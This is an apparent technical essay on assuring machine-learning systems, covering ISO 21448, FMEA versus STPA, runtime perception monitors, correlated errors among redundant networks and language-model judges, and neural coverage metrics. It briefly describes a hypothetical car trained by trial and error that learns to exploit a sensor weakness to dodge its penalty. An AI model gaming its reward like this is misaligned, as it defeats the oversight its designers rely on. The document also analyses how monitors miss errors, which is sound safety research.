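ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) is a car-industry standard for accidents in which nothing breaks. It covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits on what the technology can do, and leaves faults to ISO 26262. It is meant for systems that depend on complex sensors and processing to understand their surroundings, and it names machine learning as a case where these insufficiencies arise.

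An insufficiency does harm only when something in the situation exposes it, which the standard calls a triggering condition. In one of its examples, an automatic braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the motorway. The insufficiency is the system's poor recognition, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle. ISO concedes that such insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, but says they need different measures.

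Engineers sort driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, set out as follows:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. In the warehouse, a crouching person in dim light belongs in area 2 once the team knows that the camera misses such people. Better data or a lower speed in dim aisles could move the scenario to area 1. A scenario leaves area 3 when someone discovers it through analysis, exploratory driving or an accident.

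Nobody can count what is left in area 3, so the standard also asks for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through its example of an automatic braking system that might brake for no reason. The system must not do this more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If M is the distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions, the distance between collisions is:

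B = M/A

Suppose a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, so B is 2 million kilometres. By the 3/n rule, the manufacturer needs 6 million kilometres without a false braking to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the limit. Fifty test cars each driving 500 kilometres a day would cover that distance in eight months. The comparison is strict in one respect, because many false brakings don't lead to a collision.

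Driving the required test distance is feasible for a braking aid, but the same derivation gives impractical distances for self-driving cars. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to reduce the test driving and found that all had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and none could fully replace it.

ISO 21448 calls for a good list of hazards, though not a complete one, and a measured limit on the harm from whatever the list leaves out. Hazard analysis for a learned system therefore relies on the same statistics as the case for measured performance. ISO began studying a working draft of a second edition in July 2026.

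The forklift's log of scanner stops can indicate how much is missing from the list of hazards, if an engineer records why the camera missed each person. Suppose there are 200 such stops, and 12 of them have a cause that appears only once in the log. A rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's puts the chance that the next miss will have a new cause at about 12/200, or 6 per cent. The estimate assumes that the warehouse doesn't change, includes only misses that the scanner caught, and doesn't measure how bad the new cause will be.

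### Salay and Khlaaf on failure modes

Researchers disagree about whether learned components need new methods. Salay and colleagues accept that training introduces new kinds of fault, such as a badly chosen network layout or a flawed training set. But they argue that such a fault can only raise the error rate, making the component give wrong outputs for some inputs, which is how most software fails. They conclude that failure analysis is the same for learned and programmed components, and that ISO 26262's existing advice applies.

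They think even the stranger faults fit. A car trained by trial and error, with a penalty for driving too close to others, might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors so that they don't register the short distance. The result would be alarming, but engineers could trace it to a fault in the training reward.

Khlaaf regards FMEA and fault trees as the wrong tools. Engineers developed them for random hardware failures, and looking for those won't uncover systematic failures. The problem is worse with learned models, because designers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf suggests that the term "software FMEA" may have misled AI developers, since it typically refers to analysis of low-level programmable controllers and chips.

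The two positions are closer than they sound. Salay and colleagues are right that "wrong output" describes how the forklift's camera fails, and an FMEA sheet is a sensible place to record what the truck does next. But, as Khlaaf points out, neither the sheet nor a failure rate shows why the output is wrong. The same is true of ordinary software, where engineers compensate for this with rigorous development. They don't yet have an equally good way to compensate for it in a network.

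Part of Khlaaf's argument depends on models behaving unpredictably from one run to the next. This fairly describes many language models, but not a vision network with frozen weights. Salay's position is also limited, because it shares the ISO 26262 audit's assumption that learning stays inside separate units.

### The operating domain as a limit on the list

Khlaaf instead proposes fixing the operational design domain first. It may be possible to list everything that could go wrong for one truck in one kind of warehouse, though not for a person detector in general. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where authorities approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

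Engineers can also use the domain to look for hazards, by going through its lighting levels, floor types and traffic rules and asking what the truck might do wrong under each. The standard for driverless trucks already limits its hazard list in a similar way. An ISO draft of the standard covers intended use and foreseeable misuse, but gives no requirements for the additional hazards of freezers, public areas or public roads. A manufacturer whose trucks enter a freezer has to work out the additional hazards there separately.

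Limits can be hard to set well. *When and How Severely* (2026) tested how much sensor noise a learned driving model could tolerate in six scenarios. A single noise limit for all six was needlessly strict in four, so the paper recommends a separate limit for each scenario and a cap on how often severe errors may occur.

Another weakness is that people describe a domain using conditions they already know to be important. If nobody realises that a shifted camera matters, they will leave camera angles out of the domain, and the truck will be inside its stated domain when it fails to detect someone. The truck can also leave its domain, for instance when a lamp fails. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 allows for this by explicitly not limiting hazard identification to the domain.

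### Agents and general-purpose models

A general-purpose language model has no fixed setting such as a warehouse, and its developer releases it without knowing whether people will use it to write poems, check prescriptions or direct forklifts. Khlaaf considers its risks impossible to evaluate in general and wants each use assessed separately. To guide these assessments, Khlaaf extends the operating domain to five categories: the application, the people involved, the interfaces through which harm could spread, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data.

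These categories are useful prompts for identifying hazards, but they are much vaguer than a lighting level. A truck can measure whether the light is at least 50 lux, but a model has no comparable instrument for detecting that a conversation has moved from "education" to "human health". Khlaaf's scheme also rates each hazard by severity and probability, but leaves the method of finding the probability to future research.

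Companies increasingly use such models as agents, which plan a task and carry it out in steps using software tools. Suppose an agent assigns routes to the forklifts. An engineer can do an FMEA on the tool that sends a truck to an aisle, because the tool has a few clear failure modes, such as a wrong aisle, an outdated map or a command sent twice. But the agent could also close aisle 4 for cleaning, lose that fact when it shortens its notes, and send a truck there an hour later. That mistake comes from the sequence of steps, even though the routing tool works correctly.

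Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems. They conclude that FMEA and related methods remain valid for particular tool calls or handovers, but can't by themselves turn assurance about parts into assurance about a whole sequence of actions. They base this on their reading of the literature and did not test the methods. Their conclusion fits with *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which attributes agent failures to faulty code and model errors, but also to how developers connect the components, the agent's changing internal state and its interactions with its environment. Salay's account covers each wrong output in a sequence, but not how one output changes later inputs.

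Others are trying to extend FMEA. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version that also covers tools, data, people and organisations, with entries for unclear escalation paths and people's habit of trusting automation. It links each failure mode to typical causes, warning signs and controls. This makes a good checklist, though it is quite far from the part-by-part method that Khlaaf criticised. The ratings in such tables can also seem better supported than they are. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives severity ratings for agent failures, which it describes as illustrative judgements, not validated scores.

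STPA adapts more easily because an agent's tools are a ready-made list of commands. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to a calendar agent. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. An unsafe behaviour would be telling everyone invited to a meeting that it was moved because the user has a medical appointment. The resulting requirement limits notification emails to essential details unless the user authorises more.

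For a model that only produces text, the commands are everything it could write, so the four questions become too broad to answer. The practical approach, which Khlaaf recommends, is to analyse the product built around the model, with its limited tools and stated purpose. Few people seem to have done this thoroughly so far. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviewed fields such as power systems, robotics and communication networks, and found that none had yet reported a systematic account of where an agent's guarantees end.

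### Hazards that people already knew about

A longer list of hazards doesn't help if nobody acts on it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on studies of disasters such as the Challenger explosion to argue that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand, but money, haste and poor communication kept organisations from responding. The Tempe crash fits this pattern, since Uber trained its operators to expect people to cross outside crosswalks but did not design its software to handle such crossings.

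A hazard can also be listed while its cause is missed. Kroll and colleagues describe a model that selected American patients for extra care. Its developers worried about bias, but they used the cost of each patient's past care to measure how ill that patient was. Black patients had received less expensive care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Listing "bias" as a hazard would not have prevented this unless someone had asked what the cost figures measured.

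### Comparing the methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) supports only part of this claim. In the experiment, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used fault trees, FMEA and STPA to find safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective, but it also took the most time. The software was conventional, and students may not work like experienced engineers.

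The evidence for learned systems is weaker. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) introduced DeepSTPA, which adds the development process and the detailed functions of the learned part to the control structure. The paper compared the two methods and reported that ordinary STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, though DeepSTPA was slower and more complicated. But DeepSTPA's designers ran the comparison themselves, and a method that models more commands will almost inevitably produce more entries.

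STPA's developers have not yet solved the problem of completeness. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal way to write scenarios, partly so that reviewers can check for gaps. Language models may help fill those gaps, but they also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI-assisted hazard analysis tool and found dangers such as a report being emailed with unresolved validation errors.

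A better experiment would test the lists against what happens later. Researchers could take a learned system about to enter service, such as the forklift's camera, and give several independent teams the same number of hours with each method. Half the teams would also receive a carefully defined operating domain. The researchers would seal the lists, log every near miss for a year, and count how many had a cause each team had listed, giving more weight to the dangerous ones. They would also have to penalise vague entries, because "camera misses person" would otherwise match almost every near miss.

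If the FMEA teams predicted as many near misses as the STPA teams, that would support Salay's view, at least for single components. A large advantage for the teams with a defined domain would support Khlaaf's. If every team missed the same events, a better method of analysis would matter less than a slow, limited release with someone monitoring the log.

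## Can a monitor be simpler than what it watches, and fail independently?

Every list of hazards has gaps, so engineers also want a barrier that works whatever the cause of the danger. An independent safety function can provide one if it is simple enough to verify by conventional methods and rarely fails at the same time as the component it watches. Both conditions are reasonable to assume for the forklift's scanner in a warehouse, but they are much harder to justify when the monitor has to interpret a scene.

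### A forklift at road speed

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for two machines controlled by neural networks. The monitor for a machine that balances a pendulum checks whether a conventional controller can still recover from the measured state. The monitor for a small rover limits its speed and how close it gets to obstacles. Neither monitor needs information about what the network computed or what kind of obstacle is ahead, because sensors directly measure the quantities that indicate danger. The paper leaves monitors that check the network itself for errors to future work.

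The warehouse forklift is an equally easy case, since its scanner only has to measure a gap. Suppose the manufacturer wants to sell the truck for use on roads between factory buildings, at 8 metres per second. With its present brakes and a delay of 0.3 seconds, it needs 34.4 metres to stop. Brakes four times as strong would shorten that to 10.4 metres. If the scanner's protective field reaches 5 metres, even the truck with the stronger brakes can go no faster than about 5 metres per second and still stop within the field.

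If the manufacturer fitted a sensor with a longer range, the monitor could still use measured distance alone to stop the truck for anything solid in its own lane. But the truck with stronger brakes takes 2.3 seconds to stop, and someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers nearly 4 metres in that time. To guarantee a stop, the monitor would have to react to everything within about 10 metres ahead and 4 metres to either side, which on most roads includes lamp posts, hedges and parked cars. It couldn't ignore stationary objects, because a person standing at the kerb might step into the road.

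A truck with this monitor would hardly ever move. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 warns that overly simple limits can make a learned component behave just like the limiter, which removes the reason for having the learned component. To let the truck drive, the monitor must distinguish a person from a post and judge whether the person is about to cross. That is the camera system's job, and engineers have no complete specification for it in the monitor either.

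### Monitors for perception

When no sensor measures the danger directly, engineers can try to detect the moments when the perception network is wrong. They have five main methods:

- A confidence threshold uses the network's own score. The forklift might slow down whenever the probability that a person is present lies between 0.05 and 0.95.
- An out-of-distribution detector measures how unlike the training data an input is. A common version takes the activations h from a late layer and calculates their distance from the training average μ, using a matrix Σ that describes how the activations normally vary: D² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ). It raises an alarm when D² exceeds a set limit.
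- An activation monitor looks for internal patterns that never occurred in training, or that tended to accompany errors.
- A consistency check compares outputs over time or between sensors. For example, a person whom the network detected in five successive frames shouldn't vanish in the sixth.
- A physical plausibility check rejects impossible outputs, such as a pedestrian who moves 20 metres between two frames.

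Plausibility checks are the easiest to verify, because engineers can write down the rules and review the code. But they rarely help with the most dangerous error, failing to report a person, because the network's output then describes an empty aisle, which is plausible. Confidence thresholds have a similar weakness, since the network may produce no detection for a missed person and so have nothing to give a low score.

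A consistency check can catch a missed detection if the network detects the person some of the time. In the Tempe crash, a rule that slowed the car whenever an object's label kept changing might have saved the woman. But labels may also change often in harmless traffic, so the rule's value depends on how often it would slow the car unnecessarily.

Any safety rule triggered by a detector's output fails when the detector misses what should trigger it. *RAMS* (2026) describes a small onboard computer that switches between lighter and heavier detectors. A safety rule switches it to a heavier detector after it detects a pedestrian or cyclist. The lightest detector found only 24.2 per cent of these road users, so the rule took effect in only about 24 per cent of the frames that contained one.

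### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Much of the research on monitors concerns out-of-distribution detection. The reasoning is that a network should do well on inputs like its training data and badly on others, so a detector of unusual inputs should also detect errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that detecting unusual inputs and detecting errors are different tasks, and tests how much they differ.

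In one example, a network sorted small pictures of animals and vehicles into ten categories. It was right on 93.7 per cent of the original pictures, and on 80.4 per cent after the researchers doubled their brightness. Suppose a monitor rejects every brightened picture as unusual and accepts every original as normal. Given 1,000 of each, it would reject 804 correct answers and accept 63 wrong ones.

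Even perfect recognition of brightened pictures would not fix this, because the 63 errors are on ordinary pictures. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector for 54 combinations of network and data. The detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of all errors, even when all the unusual pictures came from categories the network had never learned, so that every answer about them was wrong. It did worse when the unusual pictures were altered versions of familiar ones.

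For the forklift, a new type of floor marking could set off an alarm even though the camera works well on it. The camera could also miss a person in a dark jacket in front of a dark rack, even if the scene looks much like hundreds of training images. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend testing monitors on whether they detect a network's actual errors. Unusual inputs are still worth logging, since a sudden increase may mean the truck has left its operational design domain.

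### How many errors monitors catch

In the same experiments, an activation monitor caught 75 per cent of errors on average, and 68 per cent of its alarms were correct. The monitor draws a box around the activation values seen in training and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside. When Guérin and colleagues left out training images that the network had misclassified, the boxes became tighter and the share of errors caught rose to 77 per cent.

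*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an earlier monitor that gave warnings on 4.58 per cent of traffic-sign images. The network had misread the sign in about 55 per cent of those cases. Warnings this accurate are useful, but a traffic sign fills the image, so the network always has something to classify.

Detecting a missed object is harder. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor for a network that detects road users from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The monitor reduces the network's activations to 1,920 numbers per frame and looks for signs of a miss over four frames, or 1.5 seconds. They tested it on 6,019 frames from real driving. In 918 of these, the network had missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead.

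| Share of error frames caught | Share of good frames that set off a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

At the 95 per cent setting, the monitor would raise an alarm in nearly four frames out of five. About 18 per cent of those alarms would be right, only slightly above the 15 per cent of all frames that contain an error. Using several frames gave fewer false alarms at this setting than using one frame at a time. The detector's own confidence was misleading as a warning, probably because frames with errors contain more objects and so tend to have a higher top score. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a supervisory signal that needs little computation, and don't claim that it could assure safety alone.

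These figures may overstate the harm. A car that misses a parked van 45 metres ahead in one frame will often detect it in the next. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes hazardous misperceptions from the rest and says that a monitor should ideally intervene only for the hazardous ones.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what matters. Its monitor reads a driving network's internal features and its predictions of where other road users will go, then estimates whether the planned path will cause a collision. On recorded driving with four such networks, at a setting that caught half of the collisions, between 46.5 and 63.1 per cent of the alarms were right. In a simulator, the car braked to a standstill on each alarm, which cut one network's collision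 rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. But the simulator specialises in dangerous scenarios, so the test gives little idea of how often the car would brake needlessly on an ordinary trip.

Such monitors are worth having. If the forklift's camera misses five people in 1,000 and a monitor catches three-quarters of those misses, together they miss only about one person in 800. But SIL 1, the lowest grade in IEC 61508, allows a function that acts on demand to fail at most one time in ten, so a monitor that misses a quarter of the errors doesn't qualify. Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor could catch enough errors, but only by raising so many false alarms that people would switch it off.

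### The arithmetic of shared causes

The other assumption, independence, matters because engineers multiply failure rates. Suppose a camera channel and a second channel each fail to detect a person once in 1,000 encounters, and the truck hits someone only if both fail. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million encounters.

Now suppose a fraction β of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as thick dust. If p is the failure rate of each channel, the rate at which both fail is:

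βp + (1 − β)²p²

If p is 10⁻³ and β is 10 per cent, shared causes contribute 10⁻⁴ to the pair's failure probability and coincidences only 0.8 × 10⁻⁶. The pair therefore fails about 100 times as often as it would if the two failed independently.

| Failures with a shared cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 encounters |
| 1% | Once in 91,000 |
| 10% | Once in 9,900 |
| 60% | Once in 1,700 |
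| All | Once in 1,000 |

Shared causes of failure reduce the benefit of improving each channel. Making each channel ten times as reliable would make the pair 100 times as reliable if the channels failed independently, but only about ten times as reliable if 10 per cent of failures have shared causes. Adding a third channel that the same dust disables would improve reliability by almost nothing.

The fault tree for the forklift in an open aisle has the same weakness, because its figure of one collision in 2 million encounters depends on the failures being independent. If a tenth of the scanner and brake failures happen in conditions that also blind the camera, the collision rate rises to roughly one in 100,000.

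### Why separately built channels fail together

Two channels of the same type can fail together even if nothing disables both, because some situations are difficult for any channel of that type. Betschinske and colleagues describe a binomial model for redundant sensors, which treats their errors as independent, and a beta-binomial model, which allows for dependence. Such dependence can arise when the chance of an error varies from one situation to another.

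The earlier example of crouching people in dim light, who made up 1 per cent of encounters, shows how much this matters. The camera missed 20 per cent of them and 0.5 per cent of everyone else, or 0.695 per cent overall. Suppose a separate team builds a second camera system with the same strengths and weaknesses, and within each situation the two systems fail independently. Multiplying the overall rates predicts that both will miss one person in about 21,000. The correct calculation treats the situations separately:

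0.01 × 0.2² + 0.99 × 0.005² ≈ 0.000425

That is one person in about 2,400, nearly nine times as many. The teams shared no code or data, but crouching people in dim light are hard for both cameras to detect. If the second channel used a sensor that detects crouching people as reliably as it detects other people, the simple multiplication would be right again.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

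The classic test of independence involved ordinary code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at two American universities, who wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar reflections justified launching an interceptor missile. They accepted each program only after it had passed 200 random tests, then ran all 27 on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests.

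Two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. In two of those tests, eight programs failed at once. One program failed 936 times and another, from the other university, failed 2,297 times. They failed together 325 times, compared with about two if their failures had been independent. The pair was still better than either program alone, since they failed together only about a third as often as the better program failed.

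Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge, so working in separate offices would not have prevented them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

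Knight and Leveson concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than the independence calculation predicts, not that the method never works. They had tested one fairly small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. The method is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

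### Shared errors between neural networks

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters or small pictures and measured the correlation ρ between their errors. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. For rare failures, ρ plays almost the same role as β, and the two networks fail together at a rate of about ρp + p².

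When both networks learned from the same data, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for pictures. Separate training data reduced it to 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.6, a second network would prevent only about 40 per cent of the first one's rare failures. But these networks were wrong on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of test images, and the correlation might be different for networks that fail on one image in 1,000.

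Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising shared errors during training. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. They crudely imitated different sensors by showing the networks a three-dimensional digit from different directions. This reduced correlations more efficiently than their other methods, but not enough to justify treating the networks as independent.

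Architecture mattered more in a test that Nagao and Machida (2026) report in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They ran several object detectors on the same images from a driving simulator and counted the errors common to all of them. One detector, from the YOLO family, had an error rate of 19.4 per cent. The rate of shared errors was 15.6 per cent when it was paired with an older YOLO detector, and 7.8 per cent when it was paired with FCOS, which has a different design.

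The two results are compatible because Gottschalk and colleagues varied the architecture only by adding one layer to the same simple network, whereas Nagao and Machida combined detectors that locate objects in substantially different ways. Even so, five different detectors still had 4.4 per cent of errors in common, compared with about 0.03 per cent expected from five independent detectors with the original error rate. Feeding five camera views to a single detector left 9.7 per cent.

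These figures are the best that any method of combining the detectors could achieve, but a real truck has to act on a single answer. When Nagao and Machida accepted every detection from any of the five, the combined accuracy score was 0.563, below the 0.588 of the best single detector, because the false detections accumulated too.

Some errors don't depend on architecture. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), ten networks classified each pixel of a scene by the spectrum of light it reflects, and all ten got the same 1,779 pixels wrong. Almost all of these pixels belonged to two classes whose spectra the networks confused. If a sensor records two things as nearly identical, a better or different network can do little to separate them.

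### Shared errors between language models

Developers often use one language model to check another, for example to approve an agent's next action. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even if different companies had built them.

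This greatly reduces the value of a panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of k models is worth when the average correlation between their errors is ρ:

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The 17 models in *Hidden Clones* (2026), which also process images, were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

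A common way to make a monitor's errors more independent is to choose one from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, using 15 models that judged whether claims were true. They read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of readout, pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly. Reading the activations also did not make errors more independent than reading the models' written answers.

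The improvement is small partly because the error rates are high, and two inaccurate models are often wrong together by chance. If each model failed only once in 1,000 times, nearly all joint failures would come from the correlation, and the same change would cut joint failures by more than a quarter. The models would still fail together about 260 times as often as independent ones.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found no benefit from using a checker from a different model family. The checkers that helped most behaved differently from the model they checked, for example by giving definite verdicts less often.

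Correlations between pairs can also hide how often a whole group fails. If three channels each fail half the time and every pair is independent, all three could fail together a quarter of the time or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 language models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2 per cent of a set of maths problems, while a standard statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The higher figure comes from only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model seem wrong. It is still good evidence that engineers should count joint failures directly.

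### Which kinds of diversity help

TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity and lists eight things that can be varied: teams, labelling rules, problem formulations, training data, hardware, sensing, self-checking methods and AI technologies. It doesn't rank them, but the experiments suggest that some are much more useful than others.

Using sensors that work on different physical principles has the best claim to come first, because it changes which situations are hard. Darkness hampers a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light. The case for this rests partly on physics, because Gottschalk and colleagues used toy data in their sensor experiment and caution that their findings don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. But thick dust or fog can impair a camera and a lidar together, so the second sensor has to suit the conditions in which the first one fails.

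*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that merging camera, radar and lidar data into one picture provides redundancy but not independence, because mud on the camera lens can spoil the shared picture. It proposes separate channels, each able to keep the vehicle safe on its own. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds that different sensor channels trained on independent data can support a claim of independence, and that engineers should explicitly model any known common cause of failure.

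A method that isn't learned avoids mistakes that come from training data. The forklift's scanner also has its own sensor, so it differs from the network in both method and input. A hand-written check on the camera's images differs only in method, so a dirty lens would impair it as much as the network. Knight and Leveson showed that conventional programs can share faults too.

Separate training data gives a moderate benefit, and a substantially different architecture can also help. Minor changes to a network or a different brand of language model do so little that a safety case shouldn't credit them without measurements.

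### Measurements that would settle the dispute

TR 5469 allows a safety argument to rely on redundancy if developers show, partly by simulation, that the redundant networks have no common-cause failures. But a simulator can reveal only the shared causes that its designers included. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that real-world experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Gottschalk and colleagues reached a similar result for neural networks, finding that proving the correlation between failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

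Engineers can still measure how often both channels fail together when the target is less extreme. For the forklift, they could collect encounters in which the camera missed someone and count how often the second channel missed the same person. If it found all of the first 300, they could be 95 per cent confident, by the 3/n rule, that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of the people the camera misses. If the camera fails once in 1,000 encounters, both channels would then fail together less than once in 100,000. To support the full one in a million, the team would need 3,000 camera misses without a joint failure, which would take about 3 million encounters.

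The truck's own log can't supply this count, because neither channel records anything when both miss someone. The team needs another source, such as people who review video from fixed cameras in the warehouse. For language models, Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. They present a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The method gives only a minimum, because two models can confidently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one without contradicting themselves.

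The team should count joint failures separately for each condition, since an average over mostly well-lit aisles could hide a dusty corner where both channels fail. It could use the same recordings to measure how many of the camera's dangerous errors a perception monitor catches at a false-alarm rate that warehouse staff would tolerate. The team would have to count the joint failures again after each retraining.

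## What replaces code review?

The forklift team has to measure the camera again after every retraining because they can't tell from the new weights what has changed. A reviewer of ordinary code can often tell in minutes. If a programmer raises the distance at which the truck slows down from 3.9 to 4.5 metres, one line changes, and the reviewer can find every other part of the program that uses the number.

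Code review does four jobs:

- It finds mistakes, such as an "and" that should be an "or".
- It links each line to a requirement, so that someone can explain why the line is there.
- It exposes functions nobody asked for, such as a forgotten test mode that lifts the truck's speed limit.
- It lets engineers judge how far the effects of a change could spread.

Reading a list of weights accomplishes none of them. Engineers have tried to recover each job by other means, with mixed results.

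### Structural coverage in aviation

Reviewers miss things, so aviation engineers also measure structural coverage. They write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. If a part never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, requires more test coverage when the consequences of failure are worse. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

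Suppose the forklift should slow down if A and (B or C), where A means that the truck is moving fast, B that the camera reports a person, and C that the camera reports a fault. Four tests satisfy MC/DC:

| Test | A: moving fast | B: person | C: camera fault | Slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

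Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C.

The level B rule would accept just two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. Both would pass even if the programmer had typed "A and (B and C)", which would make the truck ignore people whenever its camera was working. Test 1 exposes this mistake.

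### Full coverage from a single image

The program that runs a simple neural network repeats the same few lines for every node. Apart from loop counting, its only decision is whether to replace a node's weighted sum with zero, which it does when the sum is negative. Processing a typical image produces negative sums at some nodes and positive sums at others, so a single test image exercises every line and both outcomes of the decision. Because the decision has only one condition, this test even satisfies modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

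*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks and found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code for each network. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would not change this result, because the program would still run the same lines. Full coverage is therefore evidence about the program, but not about whether the network can recognise a person.

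### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring activity inside the network instead. They scaled the outputs of each layer to lie between 0 and 1, and counted a neuron as covered if its output exceeded a threshold t in at least one test:

neuron coverage = neurons that exceed t in at least one test / all neurons

With the activation threshold t set to 0.75, the ten inputs that ran all the code activated less than 34 per cent of the neurons in every network, and less than 4 per cent in the networks that steered a car.

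Their tool, DeepXplore, also generates new tests. It starts with an image and adjusts the pixels step by step to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. When they disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the image. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guard rail, when the tool darkened it slightly. The method can't find a mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues thought such mistakes unlikely, but the later experiments on shared errors suggest they are common.

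DeepXplore found thousands of errors, but neuron coverage may not have helped find them. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that such results more likely come from deliberately searching for inputs that fool a network.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether higher neuron coverage is correlated with finding more defects. They generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks and counted a defect whenever a small, deliberate change to an image fooled the network. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Increasing coverage also tended to make the images less realistic.

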